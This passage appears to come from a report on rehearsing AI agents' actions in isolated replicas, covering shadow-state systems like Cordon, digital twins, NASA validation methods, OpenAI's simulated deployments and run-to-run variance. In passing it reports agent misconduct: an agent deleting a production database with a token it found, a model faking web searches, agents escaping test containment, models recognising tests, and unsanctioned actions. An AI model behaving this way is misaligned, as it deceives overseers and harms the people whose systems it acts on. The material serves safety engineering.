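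Installation can be a bigger obstacle than speed. TClone modifies the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, whereas TimeTravelContainer runs without special privileges. On shared company machines, getting permission to change the kernel can take weeks.

### Cordon

*Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that copies less than a full fork. The system keeps an agent's file changes separate and holds back the agent's outgoing messages until it has checked the whole task. In the paper's main example, an agent investigating an outage reads logs that contain a secret key. The agent summarises the logs, writes a note on how to fix the fault and prepares a Slack message for its colleagues. Each step is routine, but if the key ends up in the summary, the message will reveal it to everyone in the channel.

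As the agent works, Cordon stores its file changes in a shadow state. If the agent writes the note and reads it back, the agent sees the new version, while everyone else still sees the old files. Cordon puts the Slack message in an effect outbox, which records the message's destination, any approval it needs and whether Cordon has sent it.

Cordon also records which results led to which effects. The log led to the summary, and the summary led to the message, so Cordon can connect the message to the secret key even if the agent has reworded or encoded the text. A filter that only searches outgoing messages for the key itself could miss such a message.

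Cordon then validates the task as a whole, checking, for example, that nothing derived from a secret goes to an unauthorised destination and that the number of deleted files stays below a limit. If the task passes, Cordon commits it by copying the approved changes into the real workspace and releasing the messages. If it fails, Cordon aborts the task, discards the shadow state and cancels everything still in the outbox.

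This design removes one of the main risks of rehearsal, that the agent will act differently the second time. The agent does the work once, and Cordon releases the same files and messages it checked. But a message gets no reply while it is in the outbox, so an agent that needs a customer's answer to continue has to wait until Cordon has checked the work so far and released the message.

Chen and colleagues tested Cordon on 45 risky workflows, which combined nine categories of existing defence with five types of risk, such as changing a sensitive file or deleting many files at once. Without protection, the agent carried out the harmful action in all 45. Cordon stopped every one, while the team's versions of existing defences, such as prompt guards, sandbox policies and output filters, stopped 14 in advance, detected 5 too late and missed 26.

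One workflow included a helper command that looked routine but added data to the settings for SSH, a program for logging in to other computers. A check of the command's name and stated purpose could easily miss this, but the change appeared in Cordon's shadow state.

The perfect score is encouraging, but the team designed both the workflows and the system, and adapted the comparison defences itself. All 45 workflows were risky, so the score doesn't measure how often Cordon would block harmless work. Cordon did not reduce the agent's success on selected tasks from two ordinary benchmarks. On τ-bench, which simulates customer service, the agent scored 90.0 percent with Cordon and 87.5 percent without it. On Terminal-Bench, which uses command-line tasks, it scored 100 percent both ways.

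Rolling back is fast because Cordon only has to discard changes that never reached the real files. In 15 trials of deliberately bad steps, the median rollback took 4.17 milliseconds and left nothing behind. The restore command in Git, the standard tool for tracking changes to code, took 10.99 milliseconds and left a median of 73 differences, mainly because Git ignores files it isn't tracking. A more thorough set of Git commands let the agent resume successfully in 12 of the 15 trials but failed to restore file permissions in the other three.

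Cordon can't roll back an email or a payment after releasing it. If Cordon crashes while sending one, it won't try again unless it has evidence that the first attempt failed, since a second payment could be worse than a missing one. It also can't undo changes made through a plugin it doesn't support, so it either blocks such actions or records that they happened outside its control. To save time, its file snapshots leave out some folders that change often, including the one where Git keeps a project's history, so an operator would have to protect that history separately.

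### A copy of an attacked network

Repairing a network after a cyberattack involves many machines, and a wrong command can cut off working services or destroy evidence. *Agentic Incident Response through Digital Twin-Enhanced Multiscale Planning* (Gao, Li and Hammar, August 2026) presents a system that tries recovery commands in a digital twin of the affected network. An operator could build such a twin by taking snapshots of the machines and starting the copies in a private cloud.

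The experiments used a small company network built from containers. It had a gateway with an intrusion detector, a client machine that launched the attacks, and five servers for remote login, file sharing and web services. It was a digital twin only in a loose sense, because it did not track changes in a real network.

The system uses a fairly small language model, which the researchers trained further on a dataset of 68,000 incidents and responses. Recovery then proceeds in a loop:

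1. The model reads the logs and alerts and infers the attacker's methods. It does this ten times, and the system keeps the methods that appear in more than half of the answers.
2. The system tries those methods in the twin to estimate how easily the attacker could move from one server to another.
3. It uses the estimates to simulate different repair orders and chooses which server to repair next.
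4. The model proposes several commands for that server and the steps that might follow. The system tests them in the twin and rules out any that don't run.
5. The system executes the command with the shortest expected recovery time in the twin, and the model uses the result to update its estimate of the server's condition.

The loop continues until the system has taken each affected server through six stages, from containing the attack to restoring service.

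The researchers tested attacks on three, four and five servers, with 50 runs for each result. Their system fully recovered the network in about 90 percent of runs. Four frontier models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, stayed below 75 percent, and two earlier response systems scored between 50 and 65 percent. One of those two also simulated future steps but didn't test its commands in a twin, so the comparison gives some reason to think the testing helped.

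But the researchers also scored every system inside the twin, which let their own system try its commands in the same environment where they would be scored. No command ran on a separate live network, so the results can't show how many commands would pass in the twin but fail on the real machines because the two differ.

The system's recovery times averaged 15.1 percent shorter than the frontier models', but they exclude the time spent on planning, model thinking and testing in the twin. An attacker can spread further during that time. Gao and colleagues also point out that a failed test adds delay, because the system has to generate new commands and reset the twin.

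*SENTINEL-RL* describes a similar twin for checking containment commands but reports no results for it. A twin of a pump or reactor uses equations and sensor readings instead of copied machines, so simplified physics becomes another source of error.

### Services imitated by a language model

If an operator can't copy a service, a language model can write the replies the service might give. An early example was ToolEmu, which Ruan and colleagues released in 2023. A model read a tool's description and the agent's request, then wrote a plausible response. This let the researchers test agents with 36 sets of tools, including ones for banking and email, without building them. Human reviewers judged that about 69 percent of the failures ToolEmu identified would also be failures with real tools.

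To build an imitation, a developer gives a language model the service's documentation, examples of real replies, and a record of everything the agent has done so far. Without the record, the model might confirm that an account no longer exists and then return its balance two steps later. Developers can avoid much of this problem by using the model only for the parts that ordinary code can't handle. In τ-bench, for example, code maintains the shop's or airline's database, and a language model plays the customer. OpenAI also uses a tool simulator and scores how realistic it is.

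An imitation is easy to build and adapt, but it contains only what its builder has supplied. If the agent tells it to delete customer 4,182, it may report that the customer had no unpaid invoices because that is plausible, even if the real customer has three. An operator can use it to find out what the agent does when a bank declines a payment, but not whether the bank will decline the payment the agent is about to make.

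### Other people's systems

All of these replicas are limited because an operator can't copy systems that belong to someone else. A company can copy its own ledger, but not its bank, the tax office or the people who will read its emails, because it has neither access to their internal state nor the authority to duplicate it.

Designers deal with this limit in different ways. TClone disconnects its copies from outside servers, and Cordon holds messages until the task passes its checks. Ang and colleagues suggest imitating outside services with recorded or predicted replies, unless a service provides versions of itself for its customers to use.

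Planarian sends the real request but prepares to undo it. For a database, it saves the rows a command will change, runs the command, and records which rows were affected, all in one transaction. To roll back, it restores the old rows and deletes any new ones, working backwards from the latest command. It refuses requests it can't undo, and the prototype supports only database commands.

That makes Planarian useful for recovery, but it doesn't rehearse remote actions. The change is live until Planarian reverses it, and a customer or another program may respond in the meantime. If a service can be restored only this way, Planarian also bars forked copies of the agent from using that service, because they would interfere with one another.

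Some banks and payment companies offer test accounts, which can reveal a badly formed request or a missing field. But a test account doesn't hold the company's real balance, and it may not apply the same fraud checks as the live service. Rehearsing a payment run can show that the company would send the right 400 requests, but not that the bank would accept them, so the record of the rehearsal should make clear which replies came from a substitute.

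### The isolation rule

A replica should contain no live credentials and have no network access to anything outside it. An ordinary fork doesn't meet this requirement because it copies saved passwords, access tokens and logged-in browser sessions. An access token usually still works from the copy, so a command the operator thinks is a trial may reach the live system.

The operator therefore has to search the copy's files, settings and memory for credentials, and replace them with dummies that work only inside the replica. The search has to include files unrelated to the task, because the agent that deleted the PocketOS database found its token in one. Dummies are better than blanks because the agent can still log in with them.

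Both parts of the rule are necessary. An agent with no credentials can still send customer data to a public website if it has an open internet connection. If the agent has a live credential but no connection, it can write the credential into a script that the operator later approves and runs on the live system.

The safest network setting blocks everything the operator hasn't specifically allowed. Cordon blocks network access by default when it runs commands. If a tool needs a connection, Cordon sends the traffic through a local relay that permits only listed destinations and keeps a record. For a rehearsal, that list should contain only other replicas.

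Huang and colleagues also limit what an agent can reach within its copy of the desktop. They record which files and operating-system functions people use in each application, and set the agent's permissions from that record. An unrestricted desktop exposed more than 100,000 files and 400 system functions, while typical tasks used about a quarter of the functions and a tiny fraction of the files. The method works less well for some of the tasks an operator may most want to rehearse, such as installing software or changing system settings, because these tasks need unusual access to many parts of the machine.

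Singh and colleagues warn that joining test environments can create a new path for data or commands to escape. Even if a machine is simulated, the software controlling it may hold a real credential or a connection to a live service. They consider containment strong only when someone has tested the boundary. Agents in some tests have reached real outsiders, so before each rehearsal an operator should try to contact a live server from inside the replica and confirm that the attempt fails.

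A digital twin needs fresh data from the system it represents, so the operator can't cut the twin off completely. The connection should carry data only into the twin, so that commands can't travel back to that system.

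## Checking that the replica is close enough

A replica can be complete, recent and safely isolated, and still respond differently from the plant. Before relying on a replica, an operator needs evidence that it responds like the plant in the ways that matter for the decision. Engineers gather this evidence through two kinds of checks, verification and validation.

### Verification and validation

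NASA's *Standard for Models and Simulations* (NASA-STD-7009B, 2024) defines verification as checking that a model meets its own specification, and validation as checking how accurately the model represents the real system for its intended use.

If engineers specify that deleting a customer removes one row, a replica that does so passes verification. But if the live database also removes the customer's invoices, the replica is not valid for rehearsing deletions. The emulator that failed to reveal Starliner's missing valve map had this kind of problem.

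NASA's handbook for applying the standard (2026) recommends verifying a model before comparing it with the real system. Otherwise, engineers who find a mismatch can't tell whether they made a programming mistake or misunderstood how the system works. For a fork, verification mostly means checking that the copy is complete, with the same software versions and row counts in each table.

Validation begins with what NASA calls conceptual validation, which means comparing the replica's design with what people know about the plant. This might show, for example, that the design leaves out invoices. Empirical validation comes later and means comparing the working replica's responses with a referent, which is data from the plant or, if there is none, from a similar system or a more detailed model.

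The referent, meaning the data the replica is compared against, needs checking too. NASA warns of "model builder's risk", which is rejecting a valid model, and "model user's risk", which is accepting an invalid one. The second can be more dangerous, because faulty data may agree with a faulty model, so nobody has a reason to look further. This could easily happen with a database log that records only whether each command succeeded. A replica that always returns "success" would match a log of successful commands even if it deleted the wrong rows.

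### NASA's working method

NASA developed its standard partly in response to the investigation of the Columbia space shuttle accident. It applies to any kind of model and sets no pass mark. Instead, it requires people to work out how good their evidence is and report that to whoever makes the decision. The core of the method has five steps:

1. **State the intended use.** The developers record what the model covers, what results they expect, the range over which they plan to validate it, and which decisions it will inform.
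2. **Set the acceptance criteria.** These include how closely the model must match the referent. They should come before the comparison, because a team short of time or money may otherwise accept whatever match it gets.
3. **Compare, and record the domain of validation.** This is the region of inputs in which the model and the referent agree. One match validates only a point, so engineers vary the inputs to find the region's edges.
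4. **Rate the evidence.** Each of 11 factors gets a level from 0 to 4.
5. **Check each new use against the domain.** If a use falls outside it, the results must carry a warning.

A replica may be accurate under different conditions for different outputs. It might correctly predict which rows a deletion removes for jobs of any size, but how long the deletion takes only for small jobs.

Five of the factors concern the model's capability: the quality and origin of the data used to build it, verification, validation, technical review, and how well the developers managed their work. The other six concern a particular set of results: how well the model suits the proposed use, the quality and origin of the inputs, the treatment of uncertainty, how well people know which inputs most affect the results, technical review, and management of the analysis. The table gives shortened definitions of the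 levels for two of the factors.

| Level | Validation | Suitability for the proposed use |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | All outputs match the real system in its real environment, over its full range of operation | Within the domain of validation and nearly identical to earlier uses |
| 3 | All important outputs match the real system in a representative environment, over much of its range | Within the range where the model is verified, with minor differences from earlier uses |
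| 2 | Some important outputs match a similar system | Within the model's limits, with moderate differences from earlier uses |
| 1 | The design is sound on paper | The right type of model, but a new or very different use |
| 0 | Not enough evidence | Not enough evidence |

To reach a level, a model must meet every condition for that level, and NASA advises against combining the factors into one score. A replica with excellent data and favourable reviews still can't get above level 1 for validation if nobody has compared it with anything real, and an average would hide that weakness.

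A model can reach level 4 without being very detailed. NASA's handbook describes a model that predicts the current from the International Space Station's solar arrays as parts of the station shade them. The model simplifies the station's shape and includes little of the light reflected from nearby hardware, but its predictions agreed with measurements from orbit, and NASA considers it to meet the level 4 conditions for validation.

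A model of a one-of-a-kind spacecraft can't get above level 3 before the first mission, because nobody has data from the actual vehicle in flight. But a company rehearsing database deletions has probably had staff delete accounts before, so it can compare the replica with live results even if the agent has never acted.

NASA lets people use a model outside its domain of validation, but they must label the results with the type of limit they exceeded, how far they exceeded it, and the likely consequences. For an agent's action, that label should go on the approval request, where the person deciding will see it.

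### When part of the replica is an AI model

The 2026 handbook added guidance on AI models, which engineers increasingly use in place of slower physics simulations. NASA considers its usual methods applicable in most cases where an AI model predicts how a real system will respond, with allowance for extra risks. These methods are less suited to AI that only supports the work, such as a chatbot or note-taker.

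The handbook largely leaves generative AI out of its scope. But a language model that imitates a bank is meant to predict how the real bank would reply, so there is a good case for assessing it like the models the handbook does cover. The agent under test doesn't represent another system. NASA's validation levels can therefore describe how good the replica is, but not how safe the agent is.

NASA recommends checking an AI model by examining its training data, the choices its developers made, and its performance on independent data. The training data should cover both normal and abnormal conditions, and shouldn't be so clean that the model fails on noisy real inputs.

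An operator using a commercial language model usually can't inspect its training data. NASA points out that even "open" models often come with their weights (the numbers that training produced) but without the data. The main evidence is therefore a comparison with the plant. This comparison can mislead if developers tune the model on the same examples they use to test it, because the model may then do well on those examples and badly on others. NASA's remedy is to tune on some of the examples and keep the rest for testing.

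A replica that matches the live system can also go out of date. NASA's *Artificial Intelligence And Software Assurance* lists drift and supply-chain changes among the problems that set AI apart from conventional software. If a provider updates the language model behind the simulated bank, the operator has to repeat the comparison.

### Replaying past live actions

An operator can validate the replica by checking it against past live actions. For each one, the operator restores the replica to the live system's state just before the action, runs the recorded commands, and compares the resulting changes with those that occurred live. The agent doesn't choose anything during the replay, so variation in its behavior can't cause a mismatch. This only works if the operator has saved the earlier states or can reconstruct them.

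A hypothetical company wants to rehearse deletions of up to 500 accounts at a time. It requires the replica and the live database to lose exactly the same rows. It decides in advance that a kind of job enters the domain of validation only after at least 20 replays, all of which must match. It then replays 200 past jobs.

| Kind of job | Replayed | Matched | Within the domain? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–100 accounts, separate billing | 125 | 125 | Yes |
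| 101–500 accounts, separate billing | 47 | 47 | Yes |
| More than 500 accounts, separate billing | 3 | 3 | Not enough evidence |
| Some accounts share billing | 25 | 19 | No |

Altogether, 194 of the 200 jobs match, or 97 percent. If the company had required only a 95 percent match overall, the replica would have passed despite getting 24 percent of the shared-billing jobs wrong. The three large jobs provide little evidence of accuracy, since a replica that got one large job in ten wrong would still match all three 73 percent of the time.

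Suppose the agent proposes deleting 420 accounts, 12 of which share billing with another customer. The job is outside the domain, so the company notes on the rehearsal's result that 12 accounts share billing, that the replica got 6 of 25 such jobs wrong, and that the live deletion might remove another customer's invoices. The company could instead split the job, rehearsing the deletion of the other 408 accounts and having someone deal with the 12 by hand.

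An engineer could also repair the replica. They might study 15 of the 25 shared-billing jobs, discover that the replica lacks a database rule, and add it. The remaining 10 jobs are a fairer test of the repair than the 15 the engineer studied. But even if all 10 match, the company needs 10 more shared-billing jobs to reach its minimum. It should also replay the other 175 jobs, because a change that improves one case can make another worse. NASA gives the same warning about tuning flight simulations.

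Replay provides the most evidence about actions that people have often taken, and those may not be the most dangerous ones. If nobody has ever merged two customer databases, there is no past merge to replay. Nuclear simulators have the same weakness with serious accidents. The evidence also becomes outdated when the real system changes. NASA requires a model's usage guidance to include obsolescence criteria, which identify when such a change makes the model invalid. For a database, these changes might include a new deletion rule or a newly connected service.

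### OpenAI's simulated deployments

OpenAI has tested a similar idea on a much larger scale. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, used old conversations to forecast how often a new model would misbehave after release. Unlike the replay of fixed commands, this method lets the new model choose its own response:

1. The team samples recent ChatGPT conversations with the previous model, after removing identifying information.
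2. It keeps each conversation up to one of the user's messages and discards the rest.
3. The new model writes the next response.
4. An automated audit looks for new kinds of misbehaviour, and a language model working as a grader counts the known kinds.
5. After release, the team applies the same grading to live conversations and compares the rates with its forecasts.

The study used about 1.3 million conversations from four deployments of GPT-5-series models between August 2025 and March 2026. It tracked 20 categories of misbehaviour, including hateful content, invented facts and false claims about using tools. The forecasts for the earlier models were retrospective. The team revised its GPT-5.4 forecasts after the model's release, but before looking at the live results it would use to judge them.

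The simulation was fairly good at predicting whether a kind of misbehaviour would become more or less common. When a live rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, it predicted the right direction 84 percent of the time. The team also compared it with an existing OpenAI test made of prompts that had caused trouble before. For the types of content both methods covered, the simulation predicted the right direction for 12 of 13 such changes, compared with 7 for the existing test.

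The predicted rates were less precise, though generally within a factor of two to five of the live rates. Across 60 forecasts, predicted and live rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. For GPT-5.4, the simulation did no better overall than assuming that each rate would stay the same as the old model's. It was closer than that assumption in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the other 9, so it was most useful when the new model behaved differently from the old one.

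A replica can reveal that a problem exists and still badly underestimate how common it is. One example is "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. The team found that its audit would have discovered this behaviour before the release of GPT-5.1, the model in which it first appeared. But in the largest error for GPT-5.4, the team predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses and the live rate was 35.2, about 21 times the prediction. Assuming no change from the previous model's rate of 11.0 would have given a much better forecast.

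Williams and colleagues looked for the source of such errors by having GPT-5.4 respond again to conversations from its own deployment. The model and the kind of conversation matched the live ones, so any remaining difference in rates came mainly from the simulated environment. They then isolated the effect of using an outdated sample by comparing these results with GPT-5.4's responses to the older conversations.

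For example, suppose a behaviour occurs 30 times per 100,000 live responses. In the simulation, the model shows it 10 times per 100,000 on its own conversations and 8 times per 100,000 on the old ones. The environment lowers the rate by a factor of 3 and the old sample lowers it by a further factor of 1.25, so the simulation underestimates the live rate by a factor of 3.75. If the old conversations had produced 12 cases per 100,000 instead, the two errors would have partly cancelled, and the simulation would have underestimated the live rate by a factor of only 2.5.

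In the study, the environment caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the biggest error would have fallen from a factor of 21 to about 2.5. The team suspects the main cause was a mismatch between the software that generated the simulated responses and the software that served live users. Realistic conversations had not made up for this mismatch, which the team has since corrected.

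### Realistic tools and single actions

Agents that use tools are harder to simulate, because a tool's reply can depend on files and services outside the conversation. Williams and colleagues studied this with about 120,000 records of OpenAI employees using Codex, the company's coding agent. A language model imitated the tools, with four aids:

- **The original record.** If the new agent made the same request as the old one, the simulator could return the same reply, including any temporary failure.
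- **The code as it was at the time.** The simulator could run commands on a copy of the project and return the actual output.
- **Past requests and replies.** A searchable database showed what each tool's replies usually looked like.
- **Read-only access to network services.** The simulator could look up information without changing anything.

The team then showed another model a real and a simulated continuation of the same task and asked which was real. The model picked the simulated one 11.6 percent of the time without the aids and 49.5 percent of the time with all four, just under the 50 percent expected from guessing.

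That is a large improvement in plausibility, but it does not show whether each reply was correct. The replay method above is better at catching plausible but false replies because it checks the facts of a particular case.

Williams and colleagues also measured evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. They asked GPT-5.2 to judge whether records of its behaviour came from tests or real use. It judged 98.9 to 100 percent of the records from conventional tests to be tests, compared with 5.38 percent of live conversations. In its written reasoning, it mentioned being in an alignment test in 1.2 to 26.8 percent of records from such tests, but in only 0.018 percent of live conversations. The rates in simulated conversations were within a factor of 2.6 of the live rates on these two measures and on a third, which counted reasoning about oversight.

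This is encouraging evidence that a simulation can avoid some of the cues that reveal conventional tests as tests. But the measurements come from ChatGPT conversations, which begin with messages from real users. An agent in a replica may also notice odd file dates, dummy credentials or a mailbox that nobody seems to use.

The study's forecasts are useful for deciding whether to release a model, because that decision depends on how the model will behave across many conversations. They can't show whether a particular action is safe. Even if an operator knew that an agent would delete the wrong record in 20 of 100,000 tasks, they wouldn't know whether the deletion awaiting approval was one of the 20. A simulation can also miss rare failures. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10 percent chance of appearing in a simulation of one million.

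### Finding the cause of a mismatch

When a live action turns out differently from its rehearsal, the operator needs to know whether to correct the agent or the replica. *Testing Agentic Service Systems* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) proposes a testing method, the Agentic Living Lab, that distinguishes the two. Before each run, the testers specify which agents they are testing and which people, services and other agents belong to the test environment. They also record the starting state, what each participant did, and the evidence for what happened.

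Suppose an agent deletes 408 accounts in a rehearsal without affecting any invoices, but 30 invoices seem to disappear when it does the job live. With records like these, an operator can look for the cause as follows:

1. **Check the evidence.** The figure of 30 might come from a report that another program was still updating. Until someone has looked at the invoices themselves, the cause remains undetermined.
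2. **Replay the live commands in the replica, from the live starting state.** If the invoices survive, the replica is wrong. If they disappear, the replica reproduces the live result, and the operator has to compare the two runs.
3. **Compare the starting states and commands.** If the commands were the same, a change in the data since the rehearsal probably explains the result. If they differed, the operator finds the first difference and checks what the agent had read before it.
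4. **Compare what the agent had read.** If it had read the same things both times, the difference came from the agent. If a tool had given it different replies, the replica or a change in the plant may have led it to act differently.

The operator can also run the agent several times in the replica to see how much its choices vary. If the agent issues the damaging command in 3 of 20 runs, it could easily do so once in live execution, and the single successful rehearsal just happened to avoid it. If the agent never issues the command in the replica, a difference between the replica and the plant becomes a more likely explanation, although 20 runs can't rule out rare behaviour by the agent.

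Some mismatches will remain ambiguous, perhaps because a connection failed before the database confirmed a command. Wang and colleagues allow for this by letting each check that an action must pass before it goes ahead end in "pass", "fail" or "unknown". An unknown result never counts as a pass. After the action, testers can't record the task as fulfilled while a required fact is unknown or disputed. The same rule makes sense for assigning blame, because an operator who always blames the agent when the evidence is unclear may leave a faulty replica in use for months.

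Simulated people can also cause a mismatch. Wang and colleagues note that a simulated customer who always cooperates can make an agent look reliable, while one who takes everything too literally can make it look weak. They recommend checking the simulated person against evidence from real people, or seeing whether the conclusion changes with a different one. If an agent handles refunds well with one simulated customer and badly with another, the operator should find out which customer is more realistic before changing the agent.

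The same reply can also mean different things in a replica and in the live system. For instance, a "payment accepted" reply from a test account doesn't mean the bank would send the money. Wang and colleagues want testers to disclose these differences. The travel and industrial cases in their paper are constructed examples, so they illustrate the method but don't show how often it finds the right cause.

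### Between the tested points

Engineers usually test an aircraft at only some of the speeds it can fly and infer what happens between them, which is called interpolation. This often works because a small change in a physical input usually causes a small change in the result. For example, a wing's lift grows with the square of its speed, other things being equal. If the lift is 100 units at 200 knots and 121 at 220, the halfway estimate for 210 knots is 110.5, close to the correct figure of 110.25.

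Physical systems can also change abruptly, as when a wing stalls, but theory often helps engineers predict where this will happen. NASA gives the example of treating air as a perfect gas, which works for many flows at subsonic and low supersonic speeds. The assumption can fail at the high temperatures a spacecraft encounters when entering a planet's atmosphere. Engineers who know this can limit the model's use before an accident happens.

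Software offers no general guarantee of this kind. A program with a limit of 500 may delete 499 accounts immediately but send a job of 501 to another system. Tests with 100 and 1,000 accounts would show that the behaviour changes somewhere between those sizes, but not where. Other differences, such as whether an account shares billing, have no intermediate values.

However, software has advantages over physical systems. Engineers can read the code to find its conditions and then test the combinations. Six yes-or-no conditions give 64 combinations, which a computer can easily test, although 30 conditions give more than a billion. A fork runs the same program on the same data, so the operator can concentrate on what differs from the live system, such as the clock, the workload, other users and outside connections. For software, a domain of validation is therefore often a list of versions and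 conditions rather than a range of numbers.

People's responses are harder to validate. Large groups can be fairly predictable on average, so a company that has raised prices by 2 and 6 percent may be able to estimate how many customers would leave after a 4 percent rise. But it can't predict which customers will leave or whether one of them will start a public campaign. Customers also remember earlier increases, so the same rise may get a different response next time. Wang and colleagues advise testers who replay recorded human decisions not to infer how people would respond to situations outside the record.

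OpenAI's data suggests that such evidence can go out of date quickly. For a typical category, the rate of misbehaviour varied more during one model's deployment than between that model and the next. Changes to the models' instructions may explain some of this, but Williams and colleagues concluded that more recent conversations would probably have improved their forecasts. They also caution that their results don't show that the method would work after a sudden change in what a model can do.

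An operator therefore needs a separate domain for each part of a replica. A pump's domain might be a range of pressures and flows, while a database's might be the software version and the kinds of job that matched in replay. The domain for simulated customers should include which customers the data came from and when. Any remaining mismatch within those domains adds to the estimate of live risk, even if the rehearsal goes perfectly.

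## Judging a rehearsal: what counts as a pass and how many are enough

After a rehearsal, the operator has a record of what the agent did and how the replica changed, and has to decide whether it counts as a pass. If the agent will choose its steps afresh on the live system, the operator also has to decide how many passes are enough.

### Writing the pass criteria

An engineered controller has written requirements, but nobody can write a complete one for "delete the inactive accounts". An operator can still write rules about what the run may change, and check them by comparing the replica before and after.

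| Type of rule | Example for the deletion | A mistake it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on the difference | At most 500 accounts disappear, and no other table changes | Deleting 400 of the wrong accounts |
| Condition on each changed record | Every deleted account had no login for three years and no unpaid invoice | Deleting an account whose owner had asked by email to keep it |
| Forbidden recipients | No message goes to an address outside the company | Sending a confidential list to the wrong colleague |
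| Conserved total | Customers owe the same total before and after | Moving a debt from one customer to another |

Rules that check only the final state miss what the agent did along the way. An agent could copy the customer list to a temporary file, upload it to a website and delete the file, leaving the database as it should be. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) therefore recommends measuring everything the agent does during a task as well as the final result.

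A computer can check some of those steps. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (Yagubyan, 2026) scored 1,140 agent runs on whether the agent used every tool the task required, whether important arguments (the values it gave the tools) matched an expected pattern, and whether its answer covered the request. By these criteria, 77.1 percent of the runs were correct. Even when agents used the same tools in the same order, their final answers almost never matched word for word, so a test that compared wording would have failed many good runs.

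A rule for passing a rehearsal can't settle whether the user would have wanted the result. If the rehearsal deletes 400 accounts, one may belong to a firm that the sales team hopes to win back, and the database has no field for that. The operator can add a rule after such a mistake but can't list every reason to keep an account in advance. Someone who knows the customers should therefore read the list of deleted accounts, which is practical for 400 names but not for 400,000.

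A language model can act as a judge when there is too much to read, and it works best with a narrow question. In *Propensity Inference*, Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026) gave their judges an explicit description of the act to look for, such as hiding a particular message from a chief executive, and refined the instructions until wrong classifications were rare. A judge asked "Would the user object?" has much less to go on. Repeating the judgement doesn't solve this, because a judge can make the same mistake every time. In *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026), judges scored the same records three times and their overall scores varied by less than two percentage points, but that consistency doesn't show the scores were correct.

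A pass rate also doesn't measure how bad the failures are. Most agent failures are harmless and a few are catastrophic, according to *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*. If an agent deleting inactive accounts overlooks one, the operator can delete it later. Operators should count such failures separately from those they can't undo. In the calculations below, "failure" means only the kind they can't undo.

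### Why one clean run is weak evidence

One run may be enough for a plan rehearsal, because the commands are fixed and any remaining doubt is about the replica and the live conditions. In an agent rehearsal, the agent may also act differently next time. Suppose one agent gets a task right 98 percent of the time and another only 80 percent. Either would probably get it right on the first run, so a clean first run is weak evidence of which agent the operator has.

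Mehta (2026), in *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, ran four models ten times on each of 200 questions. Ten runs on the same question produced an average of 2.3 to 4.2 different sequences of actions, depending on the model. Yagubyan also ran each task ten times, using six models from 2024 and 2025 and simulated tools that always gave the same reply to the same request. On a scale from 0 to 1, the similarity between runs was 0.87 for the sequence of tools but only 0.69 for the arguments passed to them. The similarity of arguments fell from 0.72 with clear instructions to 0.52 with vague ones.

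Yagubyan found that differences in arguments did not predict failure, because most were harmless, such as searching for "alice" instead of "Alice". This is less reassuring for a delete command, where the argument determines which account is deleted.

These differences have several sources, which *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) sorts by where they enter the system. One is sampling. A language model gives a probability to each possible next token (a word or part of a word), and the software around it usually picks one partly at random. A different token can lead to a different tool call, which may change everything after it.

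In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) measured how much harmful behavior can be missed by checking only one answer per request. They sent 313 harmful requests to five open models. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6 percent of the requests when it always chose its most likely token, but gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0 percent when 10,000 answers were sampled for each request. These were chat answers, but an agent's tool calls are sampled in a similar way.

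A model's output can vary even at temperature 0, the setting that always chooses the most likely token. Computers round the results of arithmetic, so the order of addition can change the sum. If a computer kept only three significant digits, adding 4 to 1,000 twice would leave 1,000, while adding 4 and 4 first would give 1,010. Providers process many users' requests in batches, and the size of a batch can change the order of addition. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) cites work by Thinking Machines Lab that identifies variation in batch size as the main source of variation at temperature 0.

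*Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) reports that the effect is significant for tokens with probabilities between 0.2 and 0.8 and negligible for those near 0 or 1. Small changes can still affect whole tasks. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) collected 60,000 agent runs on software-repair tasks and found that scores from repeated runs had a standard deviation of more than 1.5 percentage points, even at temperature 0.

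The agent may also read something different in the live run. Hydari and Iqbal point out that a database row, the agent's memory or the documents it retrieves can change even if the seed, the number that makes random choices repeatable, is fixed. Angell and colleagues found that ordinary rewording of a request could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude.

Järviniemi and colleagues, at the UK AI Security Institute, measured how context affects agents' actions. They collected more than 600,000 samples from 23 models in 11 simulated settings, mostly workplaces, and varied 12 features of each setting. Some of the largest effects on unsanctioned acts came from giving the AI a goal, creating a conflict between its goals and people's, and telling it to act independently or to consult someone. Notes an agent saved from an earlier job could introduce any of these.

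Model updates change behaviour too. Williams and colleagues found that 11 of the 20 misbehaviour rates in their study shifted by a factor of at least 1.5 with GPT-5.4.

Some evidence suggests that agents are steadier than this. *MM-ToolSandBox* repeated its whole evaluation three times with two models, and the standard deviations of their success rates were only 1.21 and 0.70 percentage points. But an average can stay the same while results on individual tasks change, because successes on some tasks offset failures on others. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), one model attempted the same office task three times and got very different scores, including a zero. An operator about to run a deletion needs to know how reliably the agent performs that specific task, which an average doesn't show.

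*Proxy Confidence* (2026) describes frontier agents as nearly deterministic, so repeated runs usually produce the same action. That makes repetition less useful for finding mistakes, since the agent may make the same one each time. Disagreement between runs is still a useful warning, although consistent agents also make mistakes. In Mehta's experiment, agents that took at most two different paths in ten runs answered correctly 82 to 87 percent of the time, compared with 41 to 65 percent for those that took four or more.

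### The chance that every run succeeds

An operator who will run an agent *k* times needs to know the chance that all *k* runs succeed, which researchers call pass^k. If the runs are independent and each succeeds with probability *p*, that chance is *p*ᵏ. An agent with a 98 percent success rate has an 82 percent chance of succeeding in all 10 of 10 runs, 49 percent for 35 runs and 13 percent for 100. If it does the task once every working day, or 250 times a year, its chance of a year without a failure is 0.6 percent.

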